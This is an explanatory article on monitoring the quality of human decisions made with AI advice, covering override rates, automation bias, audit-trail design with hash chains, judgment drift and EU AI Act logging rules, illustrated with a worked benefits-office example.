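# Monitoring the quality of AI-assisted decisions over time: metrics, audit trails and detecting drift in human judgment

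## What is monitored when people decide with AI advice

An AI-assisted decision is one that a person makes, and is responsible for, after seeing a recommendation from an AI system. For example, a radiologist may rate a mammogram after seeing a suggested category on the screen, or a judge may set bail after seeing a risk score in the file. Monitoring such decisions means checking, over months and years, whether they stay as good as they were at the start, and working out the cause when they do not.

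Public benefits are one example of why this matters. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) describes American states giving parts of their eligibility work to AI just as stricter federal rules add to that work. Earlier, Arkansas used an algorithm to set hours of home care under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and thousands of residents lost hours. Kevin De Liban, who sued the state and won, found that for more than a year and a half nobody on the state's staff could explain how the algorithm worked.

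The usual safeguard is to leave the decision with a person. The World Health Organization asks for this in medicine, and the EU's AI Act requires continuing human oversight of diagnostic AI, as *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) notes. Two roles matter for monitoring. The decision-maker sees the AI's recommendation and decides the case. An auditor later re-examines decided cases to judge whether the decision-maker was right.

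### Why the AI's accuracy does not settle the matter

An organisation that buys an AI system usually gets an accuracy figure for the system's advice. The accuracy of the final decisions also depends on whether the decision-maker corrects the AI's errors, passes them on, or adds new ones where the advice was sound.

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles 45 difficult multiple-choice questions each about food-stamp rules. A control group of 31 answered alone and got 49% right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers controlled how many suggestions were wrong. When the suggestions were 96% to 100% accurate, caseworkers got about 76% right. They would have got at least 96% by copying every suggestion, so they rejected a good deal of correct advice. On easy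 questions, which most of the control group could answer, wrong suggestions cut accuracy by about two-thirds. Caseworkers followed a poor chatbot about as often as a perfect one, and their guesses about its accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04). The researchers chose hard questions and asked people not to look anything up, so the 76% does not estimate everyday accuracy, but it is harder to explain the gap between the quality of the advice and the quality of the answers by those conditions.

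Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, randomised which bail hearings in a Wisconsin court came with a recommendation computed from a risk score. The judge's decisions differed from the tool's recommendation in about 30% of cases when the judge did not see it and just under 25% when the judge did, but the rate of wrong decisions did not change. For this reason, *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on courts, treats the accuracy of such tools separately from their effect on judges. It finds that the effects on bail and sentencing decisions have so far been modest at most.

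### One month in a benefits office

In an invented example, a benefits office decides 1,000 claims in January. For each claim, an AI recommends approval or denial, and a claims officer then makes the final decision. The AI is right about 900 claims and wrong about 100. The officers override the AI on 100 claims, meaning that their final decision differs from its recommendation. Seventy of these overrides correct a wrong recommendation, and the other 30 replace a right recommendation with a wrong decision.

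| January | Officer follows the AI | Officer overrides the AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 870 (decision right) | 30 (decision wrong) | 900 |
| AI wrong | 30 (decision wrong) | 70 (decision right) | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

So 940 final decisions are right and 60 are wrong. The AI alone would have been right 900 times, which means the officers added a net 40 correct decisions.

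Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) work through these four combinations in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* and show that the AI's accuracy and the number of overrides don't together determine how many decisions are right. In January, the AI was 90% accurate and the override rate, the share of all cases in which the decision-maker overrides the AI, was 10%. Every decision would have been right if officers had used their 100 overrides on the AI's 100 mistakes, but 200 would have been wrong if they had overridden only correct recommendations. Officers who picked their 100 overrides at random could expect about 820 right decisions, fewer than the 900 they would have got by following the AI every time.

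The kind of error matters too. The office approved 700 claims in January and denied 300. Of the 60 errors, 35 were wrong approvals, which pay people who are not entitled to the money, and 25 were wrong denials. A single error rate gives both kinds equal weight, although Axios reports that a wrongly denied claimant can go months without money.

Real offices don't have this table. Their computers can count recommendations, overrides and approvals, but staff have to find out by other means which decisions were right, usually for only a sample.

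The table also leaves out the officers' initial judgments, which are the answers they gave before seeing the AI's recommendation, if the office recorded them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, shows that adding initial judgments turns four combinations into eight, and that researchers disagree about which of the eight to call over-reliance. An older convention counts every wrong recommendation that a person follows. A stricter definition, which is more useful for monitoring, counts only cases where the person followed the AI's advice but would have decided better alone. By that definition, an officer who approves a bad claim on bad advice has not over-relied on the AI if they would have approved it anyway. Without initial judgments, nobody can tell how many of January's 30 uncorrected AI errors were cases like this.

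### Good decisions and good outcomes

Anyone counting right decisions first needs to define "right". Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, told 692 people about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. When the physician chose to operate, participants who read that the operation had succeeded rated that choice 1.81 on average, on a scale from −3 to 3. Those who read that it had failed rated it 0.45, even though the physician knew the same things in both versions.

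The quality of a decision depends on what the decision-maker knew or could have found out at the time, while its outcome also depends on luck. In the January figures, a decision is right if the officer correctly applied the rules to the information they had or should have asked for. Auditors will find that standard hard to apply when they know how a case turned out. In the same experiment, even participants who said that outcomes should not count rated the decision lower after a failure.

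### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without adequate checking. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, for example when an officer does not look for undeclared income because the AI raised no query about it. In a commission error, the person acts on wrong advice, for example by denying a claim although a payslip in the file proves entitlement.

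Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but it also led them to abandon correct first assessments for wrong AI estimates at a rate of about 7%. Earlier medical studies had reported rates of 6% to 11%.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes much larger effects in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. The researchers simulated the product and chose its error rate, so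 the results measure how much wrong suggestions can lower a reader's accuracy, and hospitals should not expect the same numbers.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work or when they already thought well of AI.

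Following a wrong recommendation does not prove that an officer has automation bias, because an officer can check a hard claim properly and still get it wrong.

### Four things that can move

Suppose the office finds more errors in June than the 60 it found in January. The officers may have become careless, but three other things could have raised the number without any change in how they work.

One thing monitored is the AI itself, for model drift, a change over time in its accuracy because the model or the cases it sees have changed. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) divides the data changes behind model drift into covariate shift (the incoming cases look different), label shift (the true answers come in different proportions) and concept drift (the same facts now call for a different answer, as after a change in the income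 limit). Suppose the AI is right about only 850 of 1,000 claims in June. Officers who are as good as before at spotting its mistakes will correct 105 of the 150 wrong recommendations and wrongly override about 28 of the right ones, leaving about 73 errors. Their override rate will also rise from 10% to about 13%, which a manager could easily mistake for a change in the officers' attitude.

Case mix, the composition of incoming cases by type and difficulty, can do the same. For example, January's claims might include 800 simple ones that produce 16 errors and 200 awkward ones, such as those involving irregular self-employment, that produce 44. If June brings 700 simple claims and 300 awkward ones, total errors rise from 60 to 80 even though the error rate for each type stays the same.

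Monitoring also covers the rules and people that determine what counts as an error. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which oversees food stamps, publishes a national payment error rate that combines overpayments and underpayments. The rate was 3.66% for fiscal year 2014 and 6.3% for 2017, and USDA (2018) attributed the rise largely to better measurement. The department published no national rate for the two years in between. Its review of how states checked their own cases had found problems that needed correcting in 42 states, according to USDA's *SNAP Payment Error Rate* (2018). The latest rate, 10.62% for 2025 (USDA, 2026), is therefore hard to compare with the 2014 rate. Smaller adjustments are made every year. USDA's *SNAP Quality Control Error Tolerance Threshold for FY 2026* (2025) raises the threshold for including errors in the rate from $57 to $58, so a payment that is wrong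 by $57.50 counts one year but not the next.

The remaining possibility is the people making the decisions. Designers of systems that share cases between an AI and an expert have mostly treated the expert's reliability as fixed. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) drops that assumption because fatigue and bias change experts' reliability as they work. It describes a method that uses the expert's record of right and wrong answers to decide when to hand over a case. The method outperformed standard ones on image classification, chest X-rays and hate speech. In those experiments, the expert's accuracy depended only on time, so the results are evidence that tracking such changes helps, but they don't show how large the changes are in a real workplace.

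Several of these can change in the same month. US states that adopt AI now will face new work requirements and more frequent recertification in 2027, which will change both the claims and the rules for judging them.

### Three kinds of judgment drift

Judgment drift is a change over time in how people decide comparable cases, so a change in the mix of cases does not count. It can come from changes in people's skill, their reliance on the AI or the standards they apply. Each of these can change while the other two stay the same, and each affects the office's figures differently.

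Unassisted skill is how well a person decides without the AI. The best-known evidence that it can fade comes from colonoscopy. Suppose the officers are still as willing to disagree with the AI but know the rules less well. They still override it 100 times, but now only 60 of those overrides are correct. The 40 wrong overrides add to the 40 AI errors that get through, making 80 errors in total, even though the override rate hasn't changed. If the officers were already following the AI on the affected claims, their decisions won't show the loss of skill, and it will become apparent when the system is down.

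People's reliance on AI can change while their skill stays the same. The pathologists in the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues relied more on the AI when they had less time, and this happened within a single session, too short a period for their skill to decline. In the benefits office, a backlog might cut overrides to 50, of which 40 are correct and 10 wrong. Sixty AI errors would then go uncorrected, and the 10 wrong overrides would bring the total to 70, although the same officers would do as well as before in a test without the AI. Relying less on the AI is not necessarily safer. If a well-publicised AI mistake pushed overrides up to 200, with 80 correct and 120 wrong, the office would make 140 errors.

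A change in standards is the hardest of the three to detect, because the total number of errors may stay the same. If the officers gradually demand stronger proof of address, for example, wrong approvals could fall from 35 to 20 while wrong denials rise from 25 to 40. The office would still make 60 errors and might still record 100 overrides, 70 of them correct, but it would approve 670 claims instead of 700 and deny 15 more entitled people.

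Experiments on rare targets suggest one way such a shift can happen without anyone ordering it. People looking for something that seldom appears usually become more reluctant to report it, but Levari and colleagues found that people stretched the category to include borderline cases. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of experts and novices telling cancerous blood cells from normal ones, suggests that the direction can depend partly on whether people learn after each case if they were right. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* found a real but small stretching effect in judgments of what counts as mental illness. If an AI screened out the plainly ineligible claims before any officer saw them, officers might begin to find untidy but valid claims suspicious. This is a conjecture, since none of these experiments involved benefits.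 Auditors' standards might shift in the same way, which would change the recorded error rate even if every officer decided exactly as before.

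## What an audit trail has to record

An office that stores only the final decision on each claim can count its approvals and denials, but it cannot reconstruct the rest of the January figures. It won't know how often officers overrode the AI, whether they saw the recommendation, or whether the model running in January was still running in June. An audit trail supplies those facts by recording, in time order, what the AI advised and what the decision-maker saw, did and decided.

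### One claim, entry by entry

Consider one of the 30 January claims on which the AI was wrong and the officer followed it. The claimant is a cleaner who had two jobs until December and now has one. The file holds payslips from both jobs and a letter in which one employer confirms that the work has ended. The AI adds the two wages together, puts the cleaner's income over the limit and recommends denial. The officer reads the file first and is inclined to approve, then sees the recommendation and denies the claim. In April the cleaner wins an appeal. To work out afterwards what happened, the office needs these entries:

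| What the office records | Entry for the cleaner's claim | Question that nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input as it stood then | Application form, two payslips, employer's letter, and the income figure the AI took from them | Did the officer apply the rules correctly to the information available that day? |
| Rules in force | January's income limit | Was the decision wrong, or did the rules change later? |
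| Model version and settings | Version 3.2, which recommends denial above 70% | Did the AI change between January and June? |
| Recommendation and stated confidence | Deny, 84% | Was the final decision an override? Do officers check more carefully when the AI is unsure? |
| Screen contents and display time | "Income over limit", in red, from 10:05 | Did the officer see the advice before deciding, and in what form? |
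| Initial judgment | Approve, 10:02 | Did the advice change the officer's mind? |
| Time spent and documents opened | 9:54 to 10:09, all three documents | Could the officer have read the file? |
| Final decision and decision-maker | Deny, 10:09, officer 14, no supervisor involved | Who decided, and who answers for it? |
| Reason for an override | Blank, because the officer followed the AI | What did the officer know that the AI had missed? |
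| Type of case | Real claim, advice shown as usual | Does the claim belong in the monthly figures, and in which group? |
| Outcome key | A claim number that the appeals system also uses | Did an appeal or a later check reverse the decision? |

Case files change, so the office has to keep a copy of the file as it stood when the officer decided. If the employer's letter had arrived two days after the denial, an auditor opening the live file in March would find it there and might mark the officer wrong for ignoring it. The copy should include the income figure the AI extracted, because an AI can misread a payslip that the officer reads correctly.

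An audit trail has to record the model's settings as well as its version. In the example, the AI estimates the probability that a claimant is ineligible and recommends denial when the estimate is above 70%, so it recommends approving a claim at 66%. If somebody lowers the threshold to 60%, the same model will recommend denying that claim, and overrides may rise that week although neither the model nor the officers have changed. For a chatbot, the settings also include the standing instructions that the office or the supplier has written.

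An audit trail has to record what the officer saw, which may differ from the recommendation in the database. The panel may have failed to load, or the advice may have come with an explanation that made it more persuasive. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written case descriptions. Their accuracy fell significantly when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. The EDPS also notes that even the colours on a screen can incline people to accept advice too hastily.

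The EDPS also suggests asking people for their own decision before showing them the AI's output when the task is not urgent, because this makes automation bias easier to detect. It cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the recommendation in 95% of cases. That percentage alone can't distinguish officers who had already reached the same view from officers who gave way, but a record of their initial judgments could. In the cleaner's case, the "approve" at 10:02 shows that the officer would have decided better alone, which makes it over-reliance even by the strict definition.

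Published proposals for such records cover different parts of the list. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2025) reduces each exchange between an expert and an AI to eight fields: the task, the AI's conclusion, its justification, the level of risk, two scores for how well the output fits policy and evidence, whether the expert overrode it, and the corrected output the expert adopted. In a hypothetical mortgage case, the AI recommends rejection because of a short employment history. A second AI scores this recommendation as consistent with lending policy but based on weak evidence. The expert overrides the recommendation, adds context about the applicant's recovery from a past bankruptcy, and adopts a revised recommendation of conditional approval.

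Under this scheme, software fills in every field from the conversation log, so experts have no forms to complete. However, the scheme stores the category of the AI's justification instead of its wording, and it counts an override only when the expert contests the advice through the interface. It has no field for the expert's initial judgment or the time spent. It would therefore be more useful to an organisation for finding the kinds of advice that go wrong than for explaining how people respond to them.

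### Why the order of events matters

The officer's "approve" at 10:02 counts as an initial judgment only because the recommendation appeared later, at 10:05. If it had appeared at 10:01, the same answer might reflect the advice or a reaction against it.

New evidence raises a similar problem. Suppose the employer's letter had reached the file at 10:07, after the AI had run but before the officer decided. An override would then be poor evidence of skill at spotting the AI's mistakes, because the officer had newer information. So the office should record when each document arrived, when the AI produced its recommendation and when the recommendation appeared on the screen. All the computers involved need to use the same clock.

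The trail also has to record choices that the officer never sees. An office may withhold advice on randomly chosen claims to learn how officers decide without it. If the trail only shows a blank recommendation, nobody can later tell those claims from ones where the AI crashed. Crashes may cluster on busy days, when officers are rushed, so mixing the two groups would distort the comparison with claims where officers did get advice. The software should therefore log each random assignment when it makes it.

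The audit trail has to label planted cases, which are test cases with a known answer or a deliberately wrong recommendation. If the office added 20 claims with deliberately wrong recommendations to January's 1,000 without labelling them, the AI's apparent error rate would rise from 10% (100 of 1,000) to 11.8% (120 of 1,020). An unlabelled fictitious claim could also trigger a real payment. Officers and auditors must not see the label while they work, so the office has to store it apart from the case file.

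### Making later edits visible

A database administrator could change the officer's initial judgment from "approve" to "deny" months later, and the cleaner's claim would no longer look like over-reliance. A hash chain makes such an edit detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a piece of data. The same data always produce the same fingerprint, and with a good method even a tiny change produces a different one. In a hash chain, the computer calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry's full contents, which include the previous entry's fingerprint.

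A toy version needs only arithmetic. Each entry is a number made up of the time followed by 1 for approve or 2 for deny, so "approve at 10:02" becomes 10021. An entry's fingerprint is the last three digits of the sum of its number and 7 times the previous fingerprint. The first entry uses 000 as the previous fingerprint.

| Entry | Number | Previous fingerprint | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
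| Initial judgment: approve, 10:02 | 10021 | 000 | 0 + 10,021 = 10,021 | 021 |
| Advice on screen: deny, 10:05 | 10052 | 021 | 147 + 10,052 = 10,199 | 199 |
| Final decision: deny, 10:09 | 10092 | 199 | 1,393 + 10,092 = 11,485 | 485 |

If the administrator changes the initial judgment to "deny", its number becomes 10022 and its fingerprint 022. The next entry still contains 021, so anyone who checks the chain will see that the two fingerprints don't match.

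A more careful administrator would recalculate everything that follows, changing the second fingerprint to 206 and the third to 534, so that the chain is consistent again. The office can guard against this by sending the latest fingerprint every night to somebody outside its control, such as an external auditor. The altered chain would then end in 534, which doesn't match the 485 the auditor holds.

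The toy method is too weak for real use. Changing the time of the initial judgment from 10:02 to 11:02 would change its number to 11021 but leave the fingerprint at 021. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose fingerprints are 256 binary digits long, so a matching pair is far too rare to find by trial.

An intact chain shows only that nobody has altered the entries since the outside copy was made. It can't show that an entry was true when it was written. If the officer saw the recommendation on a colleague's screen before typing an "initial" judgment, the chain will preserve a misleading entry. It also won't reveal an event that the software never logged. The office can look for such gaps by comparing the trail with a separate count. If the payments system lists 1,000 decided claims and the trail contains 997, three are missing from the trail.

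### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act classifies most systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits as high-risk. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a high-risk system to be technically able to log events automatically over its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and that help monitor the system both after its sale and in use.

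Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. The article gives no such list for a benefits system and doesn't mention initial judgments or reasons for overrides. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough to comply when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion about who is responsible for what. It proposes also logging the points at which a person was supposed to exercise oversight, handovers of authority, and who owned the final decision. A regulator or court might not share this reading of Article 12.

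Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it and stay aware of automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the duties of deployers, the organisations that use the system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system's operation and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk as the Act defines it. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, organisations often point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It recommends evidence such as a named reviewer, the limits of that person's authority, what triggers an intervention, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

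Deployers must keep the automatically generated logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is short for monitoring decisions over time, because an office that kept only the minimum could delete January's logs in July and have nothing to compare with the following January's.

The provider is mainly responsible for monitoring after sale, and Article 72 requires its monitoring system to follow a written plan. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, removed the European Commission's power to set a binding template for that plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

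The same regulation, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties on logging, oversight and log retention. These would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026. Lawmakers blamed delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, including those for benefits. For AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

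Systems on the market or in use before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. If the benefits office is in the EU and bought its system in 2026, it could keep using an unchanged version for two years and eight months after new systems have to comply.

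### Standards for logging

Article 12 sets aims, and technical standards are supposed to supply the details. In June, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that two logging standards had each reached a new stage but that neither was final. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, had become a final draft, the last stage before publication. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, it covers common capabilities, requirements and a supporting information model for logging events in AI systems.

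The European draft, prEN 18229-1, had reached the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment on a text. It refers to the international standard and, according to the German engineering association VDE, includes requirements on the events deployers need for their own monitoring. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* lists 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date, about six months before the first of the postponed duties applies. Once the EU formally recognises a European standard under the Act, organisations that follow it are presumed to meet the matching legal requirements.

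CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that EN 18286, on quality management, was the first European standard written for the Act. Europe's standards bodies approved it in June 2026. It covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, so it doesn't settle which events a log must contain.

### Oversight that exists only on paper

An office could meet every logging requirement and still have officers who approve whatever the AI recommends. The EDPS, in a paper that avoids legal interpretation, calls oversight meaningful only if the person's involvement improves the decisions. It lists four conditions from research by Sterz and colleagues. The overseer must have the means to intervene, the information to judge the output, the freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role.

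An audit trail provides good evidence on the first two conditions, because it can show which controls and documents the officer had on the screen. Freedom to override is harder to establish. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. A log of that system might have shown advisers agreeing with the algorithm when their managers had told them not to disagree. The benefits office should therefore record whether an override needs a supervisor's approval and how often supervisors refuse it, and auditors should ask officers about instructions that the system did not record.

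Reviewers' intentions are even harder to see in a log. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients had reported and sent out debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but performance targets rewarded volume, and many employees processed them without proper review. The EDPS also describes experiments by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Participants were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. A log that recorded only a name and a time for each decision would not have revealed the problem in either case.

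When people rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS advises organisations to presume the process is automated and supervise it accordingly. It also recommends regular external audits that examine how much people depend on the system, whether they have enough time to review its output, and whether the workplace culture lets them challenge it.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

Recording how long each review took can reveal a lack of oversight that a signature alone would not. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum examined internal records from Cigna, a US health insurer, which showed that its doctors used a system called PXDX to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

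Laws and regulations in many states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer can reject it on medical grounds. Cigna's PXDX system compares a patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures that Cigna accepts for it, and flags any mismatch. It involves no machine learning, but the doctors were in the same position as anyone who signs off a computer's recommendation. Former employees said that doctors approved the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to approve 50 denials.

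Every month Cigna sent its medical directors a spreadsheet that showed how fast they were clearing PXDX cases, but it hadn't collected these figures to check the quality of its reviews. One director had rejected 121,000 claims in two months.

One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose $350 vitamin D test Cigna refused to cover. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on appeal. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found that it had been medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. Cigna had estimated in an internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial.

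Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PXDX to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It added that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. The company did not respond to detailed questions about the numbers.

The 1.2-second average is strong evidence that doctors were not reading files, but it doesn't show how many of the denials were wrong. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, said that it identified claims the company had a right to deny. Somebody would have to re-examine a sample of the claims to find out how many were wrongly denied. A trail should also record which documents a reviewer opened and whether they signed cases one at a time or in batches. A longer average, such as two minutes,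 would be harder to interpret without those records because it could combine careful reviews with hundreds of instant ones.

### Written reasons

The reason an officer records for an override is weaker evidence than the time of the override, because people can decide first and look for a justification afterwards. Drop-down menus make this easy, since an officer in a hurry can pick the first option the software accepts.

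Asking for reasons can also change the decisions. If officers have to explain only their overrides, following the AI becomes the quicker choice. In the annotation experiment cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. The office could avoid this bias by asking for reasons on a random sample of all decisions, including those where the officer followed the AI.

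Asking for a fact that somebody can check would also help. "Insufficient evidence" could justify almost any denial, whereas "employer's letter says the job ended on 19 December" points to a document. An auditor can confirm that the letter contains that date, but not that the date persuaded the officer.

### The privacy of staff and claimants

A trail this detailed is also staff surveillance. It shows when officer 14 started work, which documents they skipped and how often they changed their mind. Cigna's scorecards show how easily a company can use the same data to track speed. If managers judge officers by review time, officers can leave files open longer, and the times will no longer be useful for monitoring.

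The EDPS warns against scapegoating the overseer when something goes wrong, and recommends looking for causes in procedures, interfaces and workload. An office can follow that advice by replacing names with codes, giving managers only team totals, and letting a small monitoring group identify an individual when there is a specific reason. Article 26 requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. An office that wants honest initial judgments would do well to also explain what the trail contains and who can read it.

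Claimants have even more at stake, since keeping a copy of each file as it stood on the day of the decision creates a second store of payslips, addresses and perhaps medical letters. A hash chain complicates deletion, because removing an old entry breaks the chain just as tampering would. The office can keep the documents in a separate store and put only their fingerprints in the chain, so that it can delete a document when the retention period ends without breaking the chain. It should mix a random number into each document before calculating the fingerprint, and delete that number along with the document. Otherwise, somebody could work out a short entry, such as a date of birth, from its fingerprint by trying every possibility.

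Checking for discrimination may require even more sensitive information, such as claimants' ethnicity or health. The 2026 regulation allows deployers of high-risk systems to process such data in exceptional cases, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that could seriously harm people. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties, and delete them once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

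## Override rates and other measures of how people use the advice

The override rate is the easiest measure to collect, because an office with an audit trail can calculate it from the recommendations and final decisions it already stores. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), expects organisations to keep such a log. Its guidance *Human review* asks them to record when a reviewer overrides an AI decision and why. Nobody has to find out which decisions were right to calculate the rate, which makes it easy to collect but also a weak measure of quality.

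### Two months with the same override rate

Suppose the benefits office decides another 1,000 claims in July. The AI is again right about 900 of them, and officers again override it 100 times, but this time only 10 of the overrides correct a wrong recommendation. The other 90 replace a right one.

If officers followed every recommendation, their accuracy would equal the AI's. Each correct override adds one right decision to that total and each wrong override takes one away:

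Final accuracy = (right recommendations + correct overrides − wrong overrides) ÷ all cases

| | Right recommendations | Correct overrides | Wrong overrides | Right decisions | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 900 | 70 | 30 | 940 (94%) | 10% |
| July | 900 | 10 | 90 | 820 (82%) | 10% |

The override rate counts both kinds of override together, but accuracy depends on the difference between them. In July, officers made 820 right decisions, no more than they could expect from picking their overrides at random.

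### The range of accuracy behind one rate

The same override rate can occur with a range of accuracy. Let R be the number of right recommendations, V the number of overrides and C the number of correct overrides. The other V − C overrides replace right recommendations with wrong decisions, so the number of right decisions is R + C − (V − C), or R − V + 2C. If 900 of 1,000 recommendations are right and people override 100, the number of right decisions is 800 + 2C. C can be anything from 0 to 100, so accuracy can range from 80% to 100%.

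The range depends on how good the AI is, because officers can't correct more mistakes than it makes.

| AI's accuracy | Lowest final accuracy at a 10% override rate | Highest final accuracy at a 10% override rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 90% |
| 90% | 80% | 100% |
| 95% | 85% | 95% |
| 99% | 89% | 91% |

Schoeffer and colleagues derive the range of possible decision accuracy for any combination of AI accuracy and override rate. Every decision can be right only if the override rate equals the AI's error rate. People who override too often cannot beat the AI, however well they choose which decisions to override. With a 90% accurate AI, this happens once the override rate reaches 20%. In 1,000 decisions, 200 overrides can at best correct the AI's 100 errors and introduce 100 new ones, which leaves accuracy at 90%, and any further override must be a mistake.

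They also score each result by its position in its range, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. When the override rate is no higher than the AI's error rate, the score is the share of overrides that were correct, so January gets 0.7 and July 0.1. Choosing which cases to override at random would also score about 0.1 here, but about 0.4 with an AI that was wrong 40% of the time. An office should therefore compare its score with the AI's error rate before drawing conclusions.

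July's pattern is realistic. Schoeffer and colleagues re-analysed an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which participants overrode about 14% of the recommendations of an AI that was right about 67% of the time. Participants corrected a wrong recommendation in 4.1% of all cases but overrode a right one in 10.0%, so accuracy fell to 61.5%. A manager who knew only the 14% override rate might have taken it as a sign of healthy scepticism.

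### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

An office that records initial judgments can see more. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures for cases where the person and the AI start out disagreeing:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong initial judgment and right advice in which the person switches to the advice.
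- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right initial judgment and wrong advice in which the person holds firm.

Both would be 100% for someone who always knew when to defer to the AI. The table splits the January and July claims by the officer's initial judgment, assuming that no officer changed an answer the AI had agreed with.

| Initial judgment | AI's advice | What the officer did | January | July |
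|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Kept the answer (decision right) | 780 | 720 |
| Wrong | Right | Switched (decision right) | 90 | 90 |
| Wrong | Right | Held firm (decision wrong) | 30 | 90 |
| Right | Wrong | Held firm (decision right) | 70 | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | Switched (decision wrong) | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Kept the answer (decision wrong) | 20 | 80 |

In January, relative AI reliance was 90 out of 120, or 75%, and relative self-reliance was 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. In July, they were 90 out of 180 and 10 out of 20, so both were 50%. When July's officers disagreed with the AI, their final decisions were no more accurate than chance. The table also shows that 10 of the 30 AI errors that went uncorrected in January were over-reliance in the strict sense, because officers had the right answer and gave it up. In the other 20, they would have been wrong anyway.

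Simpler counts do not show the change. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of final decisions that match the AI, and the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the AI's answer. In both months the agreement fraction is 90% and the switch fraction is 50%, since officers switched in 100 of 200 disagreements each month. The paper also measures accuracy within the disagreements, which does show the change, falling from 80% to 50%.

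Both of Schemmer and colleagues' measures leave out the 800 claims a month on which the officer and the AI agreed from the start. If an officer leans towards approval, the AI recommends approval and the officer approves, the record looks the same whether the officer weighed the advice carefully, ignored it or would have followed any recommendation. Counting these claims as reliance would make officers look more dependent on the AI simply because they and the AI were both good at the job.

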